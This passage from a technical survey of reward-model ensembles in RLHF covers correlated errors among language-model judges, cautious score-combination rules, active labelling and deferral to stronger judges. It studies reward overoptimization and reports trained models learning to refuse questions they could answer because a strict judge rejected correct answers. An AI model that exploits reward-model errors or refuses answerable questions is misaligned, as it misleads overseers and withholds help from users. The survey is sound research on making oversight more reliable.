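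*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend among 130 models after adjusting for the agreement expected by chance between accurate models. It also found that language-model judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, after controlling for those models' accuracy. Both studies show correlations on multiple-choice tests, and neither establishes why more capable models make more similar mistakes.

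Shared errors make a unanimous verdict from model judges weaker evidence than it looks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the errors had been independent.

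Some of those errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent judges even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. On pairs of responses from RewardBench they were worth 2.0, and their majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. Kohli also asked the judges to reason step by step on the sentence task, which raised the correlation between their errors.

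Shared errors also occur where the stakes are high. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that many of the high-risk errors of three-model ensembles were unanimous, so disagreement among the models would not have flagged them.

Newer and more accurate judges still share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Five smaller open-weight judges were equivalent to 2.8, yet their majority vote was right on only 70.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the stronger three. The effective number of judges measures only how redundant they are, so a developer who maximized it without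 checking accuracy could end up with worse judges.

Hossain and colleagues also compared two judges that differed only in their training seeds. The two judges' errors had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average between different models was 0.24. An ensemble of models that differ only in their seeds is thus likely to share more errors than an ensemble of different models.

With three or more models, the correlations between each pair's errors do not determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose models A and B are each wrong on half of all questions, independently of each other. If model C is wrong exactly when A and B are both right or both wrong, all three fail together on 25% of questions. If C is instead wrong when only one of them is wrong, the three never fail together. In both cases, each model is wrong half the time and every pair has uncorrelated errors.

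*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this limit in general and measures joint failure among 67 models. All the models failed on 17 (5.2%) of 330 problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, about 2.5 times the share predicted from their pairwise correlations. The models never all failed on a multiple-choice science question, but when Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, they all failed on ten. The counts are small, but they suggest that multiple-choice tests can underestimate joint failure on open-ended tasks, which are closer to what reward models usually score.

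### What a trained model inherits from its judge

An error that judges share does lasting damage if the policy learns it. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small language models on short factual questions, which the models could answer or decline by saying "I don't know". A model earned 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for declining.

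One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On new questions, the trained model declined to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known before training. It still knew most of them, since it named about 94% of the refused capitals correctly when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

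To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance took a set of 750 training questions and changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers. In a version with a less strict judge, the model refused to name 5% of the unseen capitals when the twelve answers earned rewards and 90% when they did not. Using more judges did not help. Judges from different laboratories tended to reject the same answers, so a majority vote of five rejected ten or eleven of the twelve, and the models trained on it refused to name 85% or 95% of the capitals they had known, depending on the model.

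Errors about single answers mostly did not spread this way. When a judge wrongly rewarded one answer, the trained model memorized that answer for that question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. A developer should therefore worry most about errors that follow a pattern the policy can recognize. Such errors are easy to miss in summary statistics. Models trained by strict judges declined about as many questions as models trained with equally frequent random rejections, but they declined different ones.

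The experiments covered short factual answers and used a KL penalty that kept the models close to their starting point. In one attempt to repeat the result on a refusal task, the judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories, so it is unclear whether the result holds for refusals.

### Evidence from outside the ensemble

The developer cannot detect a shared error from the models' scores alone, so they need another source of information about quality, which will have errors of its own. If that source has the same error as the ensemble, the error cancels when the developer subtracts the source's score from the ensemble's average. If the source's errors are independent of the ensemble's and have variance τ², they raise the ensemble's apparent error variance by τ² without changing the disagreement between models, just as an error shared by all the models would.

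Two independent checks can remove this noise. If e is the error of the ensemble's average, and η₁ and η₂ are the errors of the two checks, then the ensemble's average differs from the checks by e − η₁ and e − η₂. If the three errors are independent, the covariance of these differences is the variance of e, because the terms involving η₁ and η₂ average out. In a simulation with a true error variance of 0.625, the estimated variance was 1.626 with a single noisy check and 0.623 with two.

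Independence is much harder to get with real models. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* compares two reward models from different families as checks. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, the estimated loss in quality was 4.0 with one check and 7.3 with the other.

**Checkable answers** are the most reliable source where they exist, as in mathematics or programming. But mistakes in an answer key can look like errors the models share. In one of Yue and Vance's datasets, the key rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that a more careful audit counted as right. Models trained on it learned to decline too many questions, and in four of six runs, one model ended up declining every question.

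Grading errors may also have inflated Chen's count of joint failures. If Chen's grading program rejected correct answers to some problems, all the models would appear to fail on them. The best of the 67 models scored only 83.6% on MATH-500, whereas a vote of four models in *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) scored about 96%.

**People's considered judgments** can cover tasks that a program cannot check. Kohli estimates that ten people's labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine judges' verdicts. But people also share errors. If raters favour longer answers than users need, similar raters would probably repeat the error. A pharmacist who looks up the dose in each answer adds information that the original labels lacked.

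These people also need to see cases on which the models agree. A developer who consults them only about disputed cases will never find a unanimous mistake. A small sample can be enough to detect a serious problem. If unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, as in Kohli's study, a random check of 50 would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one error. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies a similar idea to factual claims by checking risky acceptances against outside evidence, even when the judges agree.

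**Judges built by different means** can help if they make different errors. Using judges from different developers is often not enough. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that mixing model families does not restore independence when all the judges use the same prompt. Hossain and colleagues had more success mixing models of different strength. Adding five open-weight judges to six stronger ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, although the majority vote of all eleven was still slightly less accurate than that of the best three.

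Liu changed the task as well as the judge. Four models each solved a problem without seeing the candidate answers, and the method selected the answer that most of them reached. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, this method chose a correct answer 56.7% of the time, the highest rate possible with the available candidates. A model that scored its own candidates chose correctly 30.0% of the time.

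The method works because models that fail separately often reach different wrong answers. If s is the chance that a wrong model gives the most common wrong answer, the chance of a unanimous mistake by m models is roughly

s^m × (probability that all m are wrong).

In Liu's tests, unanimous mistakes occurred on 0.4% of MATH-500 problems and 3.0% of GPQA science questions. When judges compare two responses, s equals 1 because there is only one wrong choice, so every joint mistake is unanimous. Having the judges solve the problem separately can therefore expose errors that a vote on pairs would miss, but only for questions whose answers are easy to match, so it helps little with advice or essays.

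### What disagreement still finds

Disagreement is still useful, because models also make errors they don't share, and a policy can exploit those errors. Two models cannot disagree more often than the sum of their error rates, so if they disagree on 20% of pairs in which one response is truly better, at least one of them is wrong on 10% or more of those pairs. The developer can conclude this without outside evidence, but cannot draw a similar conclusion about accuracy when the models agree.

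Kohli's results show that disagreement among judges can be a useful sign of error. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and their majority was right on 90.9% of these, compared with only 63.1% of the other 681. About 90% of the majority's errors were therefore on items where at least one judge dissented. To catch those errors, a developer would have had to review more than two thirds of the items.

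Averaging also removes much of the individual error, as the improvement over single reward models on mathematics problems shows. As more models are averaged, shared error makes up more of the error that remains, and disagreement cannot detect it. With an error correlation of 0.39, shared error accounts for 39% of a single model's error variance but about 85% of the error variance in an average of nine.

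## Lowering the reward where models disagree

Even when a developer averages several reward models, one model's high score can still make a bad response win. If four models score an answer 0 and a fifth scores it 10, the average is 2, which may be enough for the answer to win. A developer can guard against this by giving less reward to responses on which the models disagree. This doesn't correct errors that all the models share, and it also lowers the reward for good responses that a few models score wrongly.

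### Three ways to combine scores

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three rules for combining several scores of a response into one reward.

| Rule | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Overestimates and underestimates roughly cancel | One model that greatly overrates a response can carry it |
| Minimum | At least one model does not overrate the response | One model that underrates a good response can veto it |
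| Mean minus λ times the variance | Disagreement signals a likely overestimate | A large λ outweighs quality, and a small one changes little |

The minimum is also a noisier estimate than the mean. If five models make independent, normally distributed errors of equal variance, the standard deviation of the error is 0.45 times a single model's for their mean and 0.67 times for their minimum. When the models are equally uncertain about every response, taking the minimum lowers all the scores by the same expected amount, so it adds noise to the ranking without giving any protection.

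More strangely, the variance rule penalizes unusually high scores as well as unusually low ones. Suppose all five models score response A at 2, while four score response B at 2 and the fifth scores it at 6. B has a mean of 2.8 and a variance of 2.56, so with λ = 0.5 its reward is 1.52, lower than A's reward of 2, even though no model scores B below A.

Both cautious rules require scores on a common scale. The arbitrary prompt constants do not change the ranking by mean score, since they shift every response's mean equally, but they make the minimum of raw scores meaningless. The variance of raw scores contains a term that depends on both the constants and the response, so the constants can also change a ranking that uses the variance.

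### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a single formula. Imagine an opponent who decides how much weight each model gets and wants the response to look as bad as possible. The opponent starts from equal weights p and pays a charge for moving to other weights q. The effective reward is the lowest value the opponent can reach:

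minimum over q of Σ qᵢrᵢ + β · KL(q ‖ p).

To solve this, let A be the average of exp(−rᵢ/β) over the models, and define the weights q*ᵢ = pᵢ exp(−rᵢ/β) / A. Solving this definition for rᵢ and substituting the result turns the expression into

−β log A + β · KL(q ‖ q*).

The KL term is zero when q = q* and positive otherwise, so the effective reward is

r̃ = −β log(average of exp(−rᵢ/β)).

Increasing β moves r̃ from the minimum score toward the mean, because the opponent becomes less able to shift weight onto the lowest scores. For large β, r̃ is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). This expression is exact when the scores follow a normal distribution.

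If eight of ten models score a response 2 and the other two score it −2, the mean is 1.2. The last column of the table uses the sample variance, which is 2.84.

| β | Opponent's weight on the two low scores | Effective reward | Variance approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 93% | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.25 | nearly 100% | −1.60 | −4.5 |

At β = 1 the approximation lowers the reward too little, because it doesn't account for how far the two dissenting scores lie below the rest. At β = 0.25 it falls below every model's score, which no weighted average of the ten scores could do. (Coste's group divides by the number of models when computing the variance, which gives −3.9 instead.) Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles, since a single low score can dominate the exact formula when β is small. But the variance is also hard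 to estimate from so few models, and with five the estimate typically has a relative error of about 71%. A developer who uses the approximation could at least keep the reward from falling below the lowest model's score.

If a policy is trained with the same β as in the formula, each model alone would multiply a response's reference probability by exp(rᵢ/β), before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Averaging the scores gives the geometric mean of these factors, the minimum gives the smallest factor, and the effective reward gives the harmonic mean of all the factors. In the example with β = 1, the factor is 3.3 under the mean rule, 0.14 under the minimum and 0.63 under the effective reward.

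But the two uses of β need not share a value. One controls how far the policy may move from the reference policy, and the other reflects how much the developer distrusts the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues set them equal for simplicity, which fixes λ without tuning. In an earlier reinforcement learning comparison, Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1, and their preferred KL coefficient was 0.01, for which the formula would give λ = 50. Choosing how cautious to be therefore still requires judging how reliable the models are and how serious an error would be.

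### The first experiments with language models

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules with a gold reward model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had done. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and labelled responses from a policy with 1.4 billion. The researchers trained five proxy reward models on identical data, varying only the random seed, which set the output layer's starting weights and the order of the data. Most of the proxies had 44 million parameters. To imitate disagreement among human raters, the researchers also repeated the experiment with 25% of the labels reversed.

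In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, all three rules beat the average result of the single models. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with reversed ones. These percentages depend on where zero falls on the gold model's scale, so they show the direction of the effect better than its size. With reversed labels, the mean rule still overoptimized, while the minimum and the variance penalty did not.

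Overoptimization was harder to stop in reinforcement learning, where the two cautious rules only reduced it when there was no KL penalty. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably lowered the final gold score. Under the mean rule with reversed labels, the variance among the five models rose about 2.5-fold during training. It rose only about 20% under the variance penalty, so the policy largely stayed with responses on which the models agreed.

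Four or five models worked about equally well and clearly better than three. Most reasonable values of λ gave similar results.

Later tests with human labels were less favourable. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles delayed overoptimization but didn't prevent it, because every member rewarded some of the same bad habits. The 2023 design made caution look better than it does with human labels, partly because the gold model both supplied the labels and judged the results. Any bad habit it rewarded therefore counted as quality, and the experiment had no equivalent of human raters' systematic biases.

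Reversing labels at random also creates noise that is unusually convenient for combining models. It affects obvious comparisons as often as close ones and favours no particular style, so it tends to scatter the models' errors, and combining models works best when errors are scattered. The variance among the five models was much higher from the start when some labels were reversed. The small proxies probably also made many errors unrelated to the reversed labels, although the cautious rules still helped when the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters. The two studies differ in too many ways to show how much each feature mattered.

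### Worst cases over a whole policy

The minimum and the variance penalty are calculated separately for each response. A developer can instead find the single reward model that gives the whole policy the lowest average score, and train the policy to score well under that model. This is less cautious because it doesn't add up a separate penalty for the models' disagreement on each response.

Suppose a new policy improves its answers, and two reward models each misjudge a different half of the prompts. Each model scores the change as a gain of 2 points on the half it judges correctly and a loss of 1 point on the other half, so both give the new policy an average gain of half a point. Using the lower of the two scores for each prompt gives a loss of 1 point on every prompt, so that rule would reject the change.

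The same averaging can hide a rare but serious loss. If one model predicts a gain of 1 point on 99% of prompts and a loss of 20 on the remaining 1%, its average is still a gain of 0.79. Judging each response separately would keep the loss visible, so it is safer where consequential cases are rare.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, use a worst case of this kind. They train the policy so that differences in its implied reward, β log(π/π_ref), match differences in a reward model's scores. With several target models, they maximize

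minimum over i of E_π[rᵢ] − E_ref[rᵢ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Subtracting the reference policy's average removes each model's arbitrary constants. A set of targets that is too small may contain no good model, but if the set is too varied, almost any change scores worse under at least one model and the policy stays where it started. The earlier example is an extreme case. One model scores response A a point above response B and the other does the reverse, so the best policy by this objective is the reference policy itself.

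In that example, the solution is the optimal policy for the average of the two models rather than for either one. This contradicts the paper's theorem as stated, under which the solution is always optimal for one of the listed models. The theorem holds if the set also includes weighted averages of its models.

In their main test, Fisch and colleagues relabelled comparisons of Reddit summaries with an "oracle" reward model, which preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs with a clear difference in length. They built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, depending on the set. From each set they drew five subsets with different length preferences and trained a reward model on each. The five-model ensemble generally did best when the training data favoured short summaries, contrary to the oracle's preference, while a single target model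 did best when the data favoured long ones.

The ensemble worked because its members differed in their preference for length, which was also where the data were misleading. On such data, the policy often ended up closest to a reward model whose length preference was the opposite of the data's. The researchers knew about the bias in advance because they had created it. On helpfulness data without an added bias, the ensemble's policy won 49.7% of comparisons with an ordinary policy trained by direct preference optimization and lost 46.9%. An ensemble of checkpoints from one training run brought no improvement.

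Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, avoid training several models. They keep one reward model's embeddings fixed and let an opponent choose the worst output-layer weights within a region that should contain the right ones. Let g be the difference between the average embedding of the policy's responses and that of a set of reference responses. The policy's estimated advantage then falls by

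b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g),

where M summarizes the embeddings in the training data and b sets the size of the region. This is the search for the most extreme plausible head described earlier, applied to the policy's average behaviour.

If two responses move in opposite directions from the reference, their effects on g cancel, so the penalty is at most the average of the penalties the same formula would give each response separately. The reference responses can be answers that people have approved or samples from the starting policy. Comparing against them keeps the method from becoming too cautious. Zhang and colleagues report that in tests on dialogue and summarization, the method reduced overoptimization and improved the policies, as judged by people with a model's assistance.

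### Training for caution

The reward model itself can also be trained to score cautiously. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called PET, which fine-tunes a reward model that has already been trained. Each step takes the response that the reward model scores highest out of 64 and lowers its score relative to a typical response from the reference policy. A second term in the loss keeps the model consistent with the preference data. Together, the two terms should leave high scores only where the data support them.

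The researchers trained policies with about 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and another language model compared the policies' summaries with ones written by people. The table shows how often each policy's summaries won, with its KL divergence from the reference policy in parentheses.

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
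| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without the KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a collapse but the pessimistic one did not. However, the pessimistic model's best result was only 0.6 points above the ordinary model's best, so on this measure PET mostly served as a substitute for the KL penalty. Combining PET with the KL penalty was worse than using either alone. The gain was clearer in best-of-64 sampling, where the win rate rose from 32.0% to 39.2%.

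*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the minimum rule to policies instead of reward models. Its method, PEPO, divides the preference data into separate parts and trains one policy on each, using LoRA adapters. To answer a prompt, PEPO adjusts the policies' probabilities to a common scale, gives each response the lowest of its adjusted probabilities, and rescales the results to sum to one. Because each policy implies a reward, this amounts to optimizing against the lowest of the implied rewards.

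Adding up these minimums over every possible response is not feasible. PEPO can instead draw a response from one policy and accept it less often when the other policies give it a lower probability. This takes many attempts when the policies disagree, so the larger experiments combine the policies one token at a time. That method is faster but had a somewhat lower win rate.

Using more policies makes it more likely that at least one is suitably sceptical, but each policy then learns from less data. In the experiments, three policies were enough for Llama 3.1 8B and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. Adding more made the smaller models worse.

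Policies trained by ordinary direct preference optimization improved for a few passes through the data and then declined, while PEPO's results levelled off. PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons against the starting model when that model was Llama and 87.2% when it was Mistral 7B. The better of two other methods for preventing overoptimization won 70.7% and 82.8%. Since those methods each train a single policy, these comparisons do not show how much of PEPO's gain came from taking the minimum and how much from combining several policies. PEPO also produces no single trained model that a developer could continue training.

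Barla and colleagues prove that, with a finite list of prompts and responses, PEPO does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well. They measure coverage by the average over prompts of

Σ π(y | x)² / π_data(y | x),

where a smaller number means better coverage. A policy that always gives one particular answer has a coverage number of 100 if that answer makes up 1% of the data for its prompt, and 10,000 if it makes up 0.01%. The bound on PEPO's shortfall grows with the square root of this number, so it promises little about excellent answers that the data rarely contain.

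### Caution in selection and in group-based training

Best-of-n sampling can penalize uncertain rewards without changing the policy. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, compute a confidence interval for each response's reward and select the response with the highest lower bound. Their reward model is a linear head on fixed features, trained on about 34,000 comparisons from PRISM, and it accounts for differences in rater reliability. They generated 128 responses to each of 805 prompts and scored the selected responses with a separate reward model.

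| Candidates (n) | Ordinary best-of-n | Cautious best-of-n | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 | 0.7% |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 | 1.7% |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 | 2.1% |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 | 1.1% |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 | 2.2% |

The cautious rule scored slightly higher at every n, but both scores fell by about 17% between 40 and 128 candidates, so caution about the head's weights did not prevent overoptimization. Liu and colleagues also tested a rule that ignores uncertainty and penalizes answers for their distance from the reference policy. It scored 387.2 with 20 candidates, far above either column in the table. The most damaging errors may have come from the fixed features, which these confidence intervals treat as correct.

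*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* changes how much the policy learns from each response in training methods that standardize scores within each group of responses to a prompt. In the paper's example, a padded, repetitive answer scores 20 and a concise, useful one scores 8. The group's average is 9, so training strongly reinforces the padded answer (standardized score +1.66) and slightly discourages the useful one (−0.15).

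In the proposed method, called UARM, the reward model predicts a range for each score, adjusted on held-out data so that it contains the actual rating about 90% of the time. Training converts the width of the range into a noise variance and multiplies each response's push by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of that response),

where the signal variance is the variance of the group's scores minus the average noise variance. The method also divides by the square root of the signal variance instead of the ordinary spread.

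Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the padded answer and 1 for each of the other three. The padded answer's push falls from +1.66 to about +0.40. But the useful answer's push becomes more negative, going from −0.15 to about −0.22, because the method still compares its score with the original average of 9, which the padded answer inflated. An average that gave uncertain scores less weight would correct this.

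The paper tests how well the method predicts rewards, but not whether the reweighting improves a trained policy. On the half of the test cases with the least estimated uncertainty, the method explained 54.3% of the variation in ratings on one dataset, compared with 52.7% for the best alternative. The corresponding figures were 79.4% and 77.0% on a second dataset, and 98.5% and 95.5% on a third.

### The cost to new but good responses

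Reward models can disagree about an unfamiliar response whether it is good or bad, and their disagreement does not show which it is. Xu and colleagues make a related objection to the KL penalty, that it discourages every policy far from the reference policy, including good ones. Their results give this some support, since a policy with a KL divergence of 114 did about as well as one with a divergence of 9.

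A developer who wants the highest expected reward, and who believes that the models' errors average zero for every response, should use the mean reward without lowering it for uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues show that another standard way of reasoning about uncertain rewards raises the reward above the mean, to β log(average of exp(r/β)). In the ten-model example with β = 1, the reward rises from 1.2 to 1.78.

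One good reason for caution is the winner's curse, which means that a high, uncertain score is probably too high. The appropriate correction pulls a score further toward the average the more uncertain it is. If true quality has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, a score of 2 with an error variance of 1 implies an expected quality of 1. With the same error variance, a score of −1 implies an expected quality of −0.5, so the correction raises it. A variance penalty would lower both scores. UARM's weights follow the same pattern as the correction, and they slow learning from an unfamiliar response without treating it as bad.

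The other good reason is that overrating a response may do much more harm than underrating one forgoes in benefit. Whether it does depends on the prompt. Suppose the ten scores in the example belong to a substantive medical answer, and all ten models score a refusal at 0.5. The effective reward favours the answer over the refusal only when β is above about 2.4. If the two dissenting models score the answer low because it contains a dangerous dose, the refusal is right. If they score medical answers low in general, a cautious rule withholds useful advice, and a policy trained with it may learn to refuse such questions generally. A single λ for all prompts cannot suit both cases.

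Averaging is enough when a penalty would not change the choice. This happens when β is large, because the correction, roughly the variance divided by 2β, is then small compared with the gaps between the responses' scores. It also happens when uncertainty is about equal across the candidates, since the penalty then lowers every score by a similar amount. In the test on school mathematics problems described earlier, none of the more elaborate rules did significantly better than the plain average. A penalty can help more under strong optimization, when uncertainty varies widely among responses and the high-scoring responses are also uncertain. A developer can check for this by applying each rule to the same scored responses at the planned n or β and reading the cases where the choices differ.

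## Deciding when to stop, ask or hold back

A penalty on disagreement applies the same caution to a poem and a drug dose. A developer can instead leave the reward unchanged and treat disagreement as a signal that someone has to make a decision. In a training run, the developer can stop, go back to an earlier checkpoint or raise β. In a single case, the developer can drop the sample, ask a person or a stronger judge, or use the reference policy's response. Each option has drawbacks, so the developer needs to know how much harm could come from following the wrong reward model, and whether an answer from the person or judge would change the choice.

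### What an answer is worth

Suppose a developer has to choose between responses A and B, and exactly one of two equally credible reward models is right.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Score by r₁ | 10 | 6 |
| Score by r₂ | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 5 | 5.5 |

Without asking, the developer should choose B, for an expected 5.5 points. A developer who knew which model was right would choose A under r₁ and B under r₂, for an average of 7.5. An answer is therefore worth up to 2 points. Now suppose r₂ scores A at 3 and B at 1. The models still differ by 7 points on A and 5 on B, but both rank A first. The developer would choose A whatever the answer, so asking is worth nothing.

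In general, the value of learning which model is right is

average over models of (highest score) − highest (average score over models).

This equals the lowest average regret that any single response can achieve. In the first example, choosing B has a regret of 4 if r₁ is right and 0 if r₂ is right, an average of 2. Choosing A has an average regret of 2.5. The arbitrary prompt constants cancel in this formula, but the two models' rewards must still be on a common scale.

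If an adviser identifies the right model with probability a, following the advice earns 3 + 4.5a points on average. The advice is therefore worth 4.5a − 2.5 points, or 1.1 points if the adviser is right 80% of the time. If the adviser is right less than about 56% of the time, the advice is worth nothing, because the developer would do better to choose B regardless.

Whether to ask also depends on how much a point is worth. Suppose a stronger judge is right 80% of the time and costs $0.02 per case, while a person is always right but costs $5 per case (five minutes at $60 an hour). The table shows the value of each answer minus its cost.

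| Stakes | Worth of one point | Stronger judge | Person | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | $0.001 | −$0.02 | −$5.00 | Choose B without asking |
| Moderate | $1 | $1.08 | −$3.00 | Ask the judge |
| Serious | $100 | $109.98 | $195.00 | Ask the person |

In training, one answer can affect many similar cases, which multiplies its value. The formula also assumes that one of the models is right, so it doesn't account for errors they share. Those errors still require outside checks.

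Common measures of disagreement leave out the stakes. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) describes a standard one, p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that rank the first option higher. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 in the first example. It would also be 0.25 if r₁ scored A at 5.1 and B at 5 and r₂ did the reverse, although an answer would then be worth only 0.05 points. Another measure, *information gain*, is how much an answer is expected to reveal about which reward model is right. It would be close to zero for the near tie, but with two models it cannot exceed log 2, so it hardly changes if the stakes are a hundred times higher.

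### Choosing what to label

Query by committee, a method from 1992, trains several models and requests labels for the examples on which they disagree. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) applies it to training language models. For each prompt, the policy writes 20 responses and each member of a reward ensemble votes for the best one. Prompts with widely scattered votes go to an outside labeller. The ensemble labels the rest, but only the policy learns from those labels, since an ensemble trained on its own labels could reinforce its errors.

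The table compares AERO with SEA, an earlier ensemble method that does not choose prompts by disagreement, and with ordinary online training, which sends every prompt to the labeller. It gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with the number of outside labels in parentheses.

| Policy | AERO | SEA | Every prompt labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 15.3% (31,500) | 14.2% (45,300) | 12.9% (64,000) |
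| Llama 3 8B | 44.4% (18,300) | 44.4% (27,300) | 40.5% (38,400) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.7% (27,300) | 11.5% (45,300) | 8.8% (64,000) |

AERO's choice of which prompts to send to the labeller mattered. When Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts at random, the results were worse on average at every label budget, so the labels supplied by the ensemble don't fully explain why AERO needed fewer from the labeller. However, the labeller was a reward model that always gave the same answer to the same question, so the test doesn't show what happens when people disagree.

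*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat ordinary datasets with as little as one sixth of the labels. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports gains in reward-model accuracy and best-of-n sampling.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no improvement in win rates over random selection, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. The method used the policy's own uncertainty and implied rewards, so the result is weaker evidence against query by committee. But Gleave and Irving had earlier used an ensemble and also failed to beat random selection.

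Oh and colleagues found that active selection did help when training was unstable. With Gemma 2B on harmlessness data, some runs with random selection collapsed, which lowered average benchmark accuracy by about 10 to 12 points under two of the judges. With active selection, accuracy stayed within half a point of its starting value.

Choosing which examples to label saves less money when labels are cheap. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, found that none of four selection rules reliably beat random sampling. Having a language model label the larger of the study's two training sets cost only $29. Selection is more promising when each label takes an expert's time, but a developer should still compare it with random sampling and include the cost of computing in the comparison.

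### Asking a stronger judge

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) send difficult comparisons to a slower but more accurate model. Their reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, compares two responses directly and is more uncertain about pairs that differ more from its training data. Pairs whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a test with subtle errors and misleading differences in style.

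| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Scoring the whole test took 518 seconds without the judge, 3,007 seconds with 44.1% of pairs referred to it, and 5,642 seconds with all pairs referred. Choosing the 44.1% at random reduced the time from 3,007 to 2,615 seconds, because the judge took longer on uncertain pairs.

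The benefit was less clear for safety. On RewardBench, referring the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs raised safety accuracy only from 89.4% to 90.0%, while random referral raised it to 91.6%. On RM-Bench's safety questions, uncertainty-based referral did better, reaching 92.7% against 91.6% for random referral. A threshold that works well overall may therefore do little for consequential cases, so a developer should test it on those cases separately.

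Trained policies improved modestly. With no referral, the policy won 28.1% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests. It won 29.8% when the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs were referred during training, and 28.5% when a similar number were referred at random.

A judge's stated confidence is a poor way to decide when to ask someone else. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, had a language model predict the rolls of weighted three-sided dice from descriptions. Its confidence averaged 90.9 out of 100 when it had no useful information, but only 14.8 when it had a strong description and its predictions were almost exact.

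Trusting a judge whenever its confidence exceeds a fixed level can fail for the same reason. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tested such a rule with GPT-4 and a target of 85% agreement with people. The rule missed the target in every run on two of four datasets. A confidence estimate learned from data did better.

Choosing among many responses is harder still, because higher confidence may no longer mean a lower risk of error. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) therefore proposes a method that first finds a shortlist that probably contains the response people prefer. The method then chooses from the shortlist or abstains. If it abstains, the developer can pass the case to a stronger judge.

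### Limiting risk when choosing a response

If no one can answer in time, the developer can choose a less disputed response. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this without retraining the policy. It combines several ratings of each response using the effective-reward formula from the previous section, then subtracts the result from the mean rating to get a *risk premium*. In the earlier example with ten scores and β = 1, the mean was 1.2 and the effective reward was −0.46, so the risk premium is 1.66.

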